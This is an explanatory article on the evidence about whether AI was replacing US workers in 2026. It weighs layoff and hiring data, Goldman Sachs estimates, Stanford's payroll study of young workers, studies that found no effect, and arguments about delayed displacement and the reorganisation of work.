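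New claims for unemployment benefits are also low. In the week to November 7, 2026, 200,000 people filed new claims, compared with 228,000 in the same week a year earlier. The four-week average was 195,000, which Goldman Sachs called the lowest in the history of the series. In their outlook for 2027, Goldman's economists wrote that 2026 had begun with fears of an AI-driven wave of layoffs, but the layoff rate had stayed historically low.

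These figures are strong evidence against a wave of dismissals but much weaker evidence against replacement in general, because employers can cut jobs through buyouts, attrition and hiring less without changing the figures. The figures also miss graduates who have never had a job, because they usually can't claim benefits.

Hiring is therefore a better place to look. Employers hired 5.4 million people in September, or 3.4% of payrolls, in what Goldman calls a "low-hire, low-fire" job market. The Miami Herald cites a June 2026 survey by GMAC, which runs the GMAT business-school entrance test, in which one in three employers said they had replaced entry-level roles with AI instead of hiring. The result doesn't show how many roles each employer replaced, and an employer could be counted for replacing just one.

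The national hiring rate is too coarse to show whether AI has begun replacing workers. The smallest change visible in the published rate, 0.1 percentage points, is about 160,000 hires a month. AI could be preventing tens of thousands of hires a month without visibly changing the rate.

Total employment grew slowly for most of 2026 and then stopped growing. *Hiring rebounded in August, but long-term unemployment continued to rise* (Gould, 2026) reports an average gain of 71,000 jobs a month in the three months to August. *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 that month, though unemployment fell to 4%. A single month's figure means little because the margin of error on the monthly change is more than 100,000 jobs. The rise in long-term unemployment is more informative. When employers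 dismiss few people but also hire few, those already out of work struggle to find jobs.

### Industries that are losing jobs

The national totals hide steady losses in finance and in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecoms and data processing.

Financial companies employed 121,000 fewer people in July 2026 than at their peak in May 2025, a drop of a little over 1% in a sector with roughly 9 million jobs, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Lenders and related businesses lost 9,000 jobs in July alone, and insurers lost 7,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that the information sector lost 23,000 jobs in August, after losing an average of 8,000 a month over the previous year. PYMNTS's *AI Effect Showing Up in US Employment Numbers* cites a Bloomberg analysis in which financial and information technology payrolls together fell by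 an average of 28,000 a month in 2026.

Goldman's researchers came to see these losses as partly due to AI. In August they wrote that the effects were still "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by late October a Goldman memo described the effects as having spread beyond tech to finance, telecoms and administrative services. The memo is the best support for the claim that the cuts are spreading.

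However, a fall in an industry's employment isn't enough to show that AI caused it. Banks need fewer people to process mortgages when high interest rates keep buyers away, and telecoms companies and publishers were shrinking long before language models existed. Goldman's conclusion is more persuasive for call centers, where the work matches what AI systems can now do. In the same August research, US call-center employment was 39% below its historical trend, compared with 33% in Canada and 27% in Germany, according to a summary by Kelly Education, a staffing company. Employment in advertising, software publishing and management consulting had also fallen well below trend.

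"Below trend" compares actual employment with a projection of past growth, so 39% below trend doesn't mean that call centers have cut 39% of their jobs. If an industry had 100 jobs and had been growing 5% a year, its trend would reach about 122 jobs after four years. If it stayed at 100 instead, it would be 18% below trend without having cut any jobs. Companies can also move calls to cheaper countries, which would lower US employment without any AI. That explanation is weaker if customers' use of chatbots is pushing call-center jobs below trend in several rich countries at once.

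Goldman found that job openings had grown more slowly in industries more exposed to AI since the second half of 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, and few companies could have changed their hiring plans because of it before 2023. Interest rates had been rising since March 2022. Something other than AI must have started the slowdown, even if AI later prolonged it.

### Goldman's estimate of jobs lost each month

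In April 2026, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had lowered US payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the past year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points (*The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost*, 2026). The two figures are consistent, since 16,000 jobs a month is 192,000 a year, or about 0.1% of the US labor force.

The 16,000 is a net figure. Goldman's economists subtracted the jobs gained where AI helps workers from the jobs lost where it replaces them. If a designer with AI tools can produce an advertisement for half the price, more small businesses may order one, and the agency may need more designers.

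At the end of May, Goldman lowered its estimate of US jobs lost to AI from 16,000 a month to about 11,000. Fortune (2026) attributed the improvement to data center construction, which had created jobs for builders and electricians. Goldman's April figure had left those jobs out, according to BeInCrypto's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Cost US Economy 16,000 Jobs Per Month*. Much of the drop may therefore come from counting construction jobs, with no change in how many office jobs AI was eliminating. Those construction jobs do little for office workers who lose theirs.

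Goldman's other research gives a similar number. In the United States, France and Canada, 10% exposure to AI was associated with annual headcount growth only 0.1 percentage points lower, Kelly Education reports. In the United States, 0.1% of payrolls is about 160,000 jobs a year, or 13,000 a month.

All these estimates depend on judgments about which jobs AI can replace. If high interest rates or past overhiring reduced employment in the same jobs, the estimates could wrongly attribute those losses to AI. They could also miss jobs that AI creates indirectly. BeInCrypto notes that the April estimate excluded the hiring that might follow if AI made the whole economy more productive.

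If the estimate is about right, AI had begun to reduce employment by May 2026, but on a small scale. Employers hire nearly 500 people for every job that AI eliminates on net. The effect is also too small for most executives to notice, since at 0.1% a year, a company with 500 employees would lose half a job a year. This may help explain why more than 90% of executives reported no effect on employment, a finding Tangermann (2026) also covered in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*.

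### Stanford's study of young workers

A small national effect could still be large for a particular group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for such groups in the records of ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other employers. They followed between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees a month at companies that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

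They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure, using ratings of how much language models could affect each job's tasks. The least exposed workers include cleaners and manual laborers. Highly exposed workers include software developers, but also bookkeepers, receptionists and bank tellers.

Then they compared workers of the same age in more and less exposed jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026:

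- Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups fell about 11%.
- Employment of people the same age in the other three groups rose about 10%.
- If the exposed jobs had kept pace, 100 jobs would have become 110. They became 89, which is 19% fewer than 110.

Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employment rose about 6% across the whole sample and about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

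The comparison with older workers is the most useful part of the design. If demand for bookkeeping had collapsed, employers should have needed fewer bookkeepers of every age. A decline only among the young suggests that junior work has changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think language models may be best at knowledge that people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. New graduates mostly offer that kind of knowledge, while experienced staff also know things that nobody has written down.

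The gap came from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. The rate at which young people left those jobs, whether they quit or lost them, fell at least as much as in less exposed jobs. This matches what Goldman Sachs and PwC said they would do, and it explains how the gap could widen from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026 while benefit claims fell to a record low. In California, however, another team found signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

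How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Employment of young workers declined in occupations where users commonly handed over tasks, but there was no similar decline where they mostly worked with the model.

The result extends beyond tech. It barely changed when the researchers left out computer occupations, and it was only slightly smaller when they left out technology companies. It is therefore better evidence than any company's announcement for the claim that employers outside tech need fewer junior staff for work that AI can do.

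### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap, and their own checks give reasons for doubt. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25. Each row after the first adjusts for another difference between those occupations.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth since November 2022 |
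|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, which is a good answer to the common objection that rates explain it. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and that estimate is so uncertain that the true gap could be zero.

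Whether to adjust for education depends on why graduates' jobs are doing badly. If the pandemic disrupted the schooling of people now in their early twenties, employers might avoid young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, and the smaller figure would be closer to the truth. But if AI is good at what colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. They treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

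Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to other jobs. It began falling back in mid-2020, long before ChatGPT, which is another problem for attributing the fall to AI. A correction to the pandemic boom would explain the fall until late 2022, when the gap returned to its earlier level, but not the further 17-point fall that followed.

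The most serious doubt is whether ADP's customers are typical. Companies in the sample tend to be large, and the study's main version leaves out any that opened or closed after January 2021. If graduates were joining small new businesses instead, that shift would appear in the study as a loss of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey (ACS), a large government survey of households, for 2022 to 2024.

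| Industries | Gap in ADP data | Gap in ACS |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

Across the whole economy, the government survey shows hardly any gap. Part of the difference between the two sources may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. But the sources nearly agree for office industries, which include banks, insurers and consultancies. The evidence that young people are losing ground is therefore fairly good for employers like Goldman Sachs and Accenture, but poor for the economy in general.

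Even at face value, the gap involves few jobs. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the more exposed jobs in 2022. A shortfall of 21 jobs per 100 among young workers in those exposed jobs is at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary for general readers, lists the absence of widespread displacement as its first finding.

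### Studies that find no effect

If employers have stopped hiring graduates for office jobs, more graduates should be unemployed. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) tested this with the Current Population Survey, the monthly government survey behind the official unemployment rate. Fairlie and Wu looked at people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education.

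Fairlie and Wu focused on June, July and August 2026. Graduates' unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year because so many start looking for work at once. The summer of 2026 might also have been the first in which enough employers used AI for its effects to appear. Fairlie and Wu compared that summer with the previous four, and young graduates with both older graduates and young people without a degree. Comparing the groups would have canceled out any rise in unemployment that a weak economy caused in all three.

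They found no significant increase. They also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, since the official rate leaves them out. This added nearly two points to the unemployment rate, but the higher rate had not risen significantly in 2026 either. They did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations where remote work is common, which suggests a different cause. Managers may be less willing to hire beginners they can't train in person.

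This study and Stanford's can both be right. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a restaurant counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's study but has left the exposed group in Stanford's. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses in exposed ones, so total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell only about 2%. The government survey also includes few young graduates, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment.

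The high youth unemployment rates cited in articles about AI are weak evidence either way. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, which called the job market the most difficult they had faced in years. The Miami Herald put unemployment among Generation Z at 8.3% in June, double the national rate. But young workers' unemployment is usually about double the national rate, because they change jobs often and have little experience.

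Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, pointed in June to figures that seem to contradict the replacement argument. Unemployment was rising faster in the occupations least exposed to AI, and employment of software developers had kept growing, according to HRD America's *The hidden AI jobs effect in the latest labor statistics*. The August figures for professional occupations weakened that finding without overturning it. The finding also leaves out graduates still looking for a first job, because the government classifies unemployed people by their last job. If AI mainly reduces entry-level hiring, unemployment by occupation would be one of the last measures to show it.

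### Why displacement may wait for a recession

Goldman's economists think layoffs may be low in 2026 only because AI's effects are delayed. In October, Joseph Briggs looked at how earlier technology had replaced workers over several decades. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew. It dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered.

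An invented insurer shows how this could happen. It employs 1,000 clerks, and new software could do a tenth of their work.

1. While business is growing, the insurer keeps all 1,000. Dismissals cost money and upset the remaining staff, and it expects to need the clerks soon.
2. In a recession, the workload falls 10%. The insurer has to make cuts anyway, so it finally reorganizes around the software. It now needs 810 clerks (900 less a tenth) and dismisses 190.
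3. When the workload recovers, it needs 900 clerks. It hires 90 and never refills the other 100 jobs.

Half of the layoffs in the recession would look like ordinary effects of weak demand. The software's role would become clear only in the recovery, when those jobs did not come back.

Briggs also studied 25 occupations that past technology had disrupted. For every percentage point that national unemployment rose, employment in those occupations fell an extra 4% over five years. If that pattern held, a recession that raised unemployment by three points would reduce their employment by an extra 12%.

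He estimated that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of US workers, or about 15 million people, and that slower hiring could lower employment by another 3%. This assumes that AI raises productivity by 15%, which is also a forecast. In August 2025, Briggs and Sarah Dong used the same assumption to estimate displacement of 6% to 7%, with a range of 3% to 14% that includes the new estimate.

Fifteen million job losses would be less alarming if spread over the decade Briggs had in mind, because US employers already lay off about 19 million people a year and most of them find other work. The danger is that many of the losses could come at once. If a third came in a single year, layoffs would rise by about a quarter above their normal level, at a time when few employers were hiring.

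The delay hypothesis fits the history, but that history includes only four recessions. Other things also reduced routine jobs in those years, such as the cheaper imports that put many machine operators out of work after 2001. Low layoffs in 2026 aren't evidence for the hypothesis, because they fit a small effect as well as a delayed one. A real test would have to wait for a recession and then compare how many jobs came back in exposed and less exposed occupations.

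Stanford's results suggest that part of the adjustment is happening without a downturn, since the gap for young workers kept widening while the economy grew. Perhaps employers use AI to hire fewer people in good times and to dismiss people in bad ones.

Goldman's economists forecast 2.4% growth in 2027 and don't expect a recession. They expect one more year of low hiring and few layoffs, with larger effects from AI in later years.

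### The reply that work reorganizes around AI

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that a delayed wave is coming. In 2025, he and his colleague Sayash Kapoor described AI as a "normal technology" that changes work gradually, as electricity did. Narayanan compares a job to a sandwich in which AI shrinks the filling (the core task), but the bread grows as people spend more time supervising and checking. He also compares AI to cranes, which changed how people build without ending construction work.

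Bank client onboarding fits this picture fairly well, since staff still handle the exceptions and the sign-off. The argument's weakness is that checking is also a task AI might take over. AI models have improved a great deal since 2025, and if they become reliable enough to check each other's work, the work left to people will shrink too.

Richard Hanania, a political writer, gave less flattering reasons why jobs might survive. He argued that managers like having people to boss around, someone to share the blame, and loyal allies in office disputes, and that they don't want to feel bad about firing anyone. He also noted that world economic growth was slightly lower in 2023 to 2025 than in the 2010s, which is hard to reconcile with a productivity revolution. But growth figures that end in 2025 can't show much about the far more capable models of 2026, and Amazon's cuts to middle management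 suggest that managers' fondness for large teams doesn't always protect jobs.

Amodei has moved toward this view. Lichtenberg quotes his more recent remark that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job". Amodei was referring to the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of something in total when it becomes cheaper to use. His earlier forecast runs until 2030, so 4% unemployment in November 2026 doesn't refute it, but unemployment has not started to move toward 10%.

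Whether everyone can do the remaining 10% depends on demand. If each worker produces ten times as much, customers have to buy ten times as much to keep everyone employed. They might buy that much more software, because companies have long lists of programs they would like but can't afford. But customers won't phone an insurer ten times as often just because the calls are cheaper to answer. This would help explain why total developer employment was still growing in mid-2026 when call center employment had fallen so far below trend. It also suggests that, outside tech, AI is most likely to replace workers in routine services where demand is already close to its limit.
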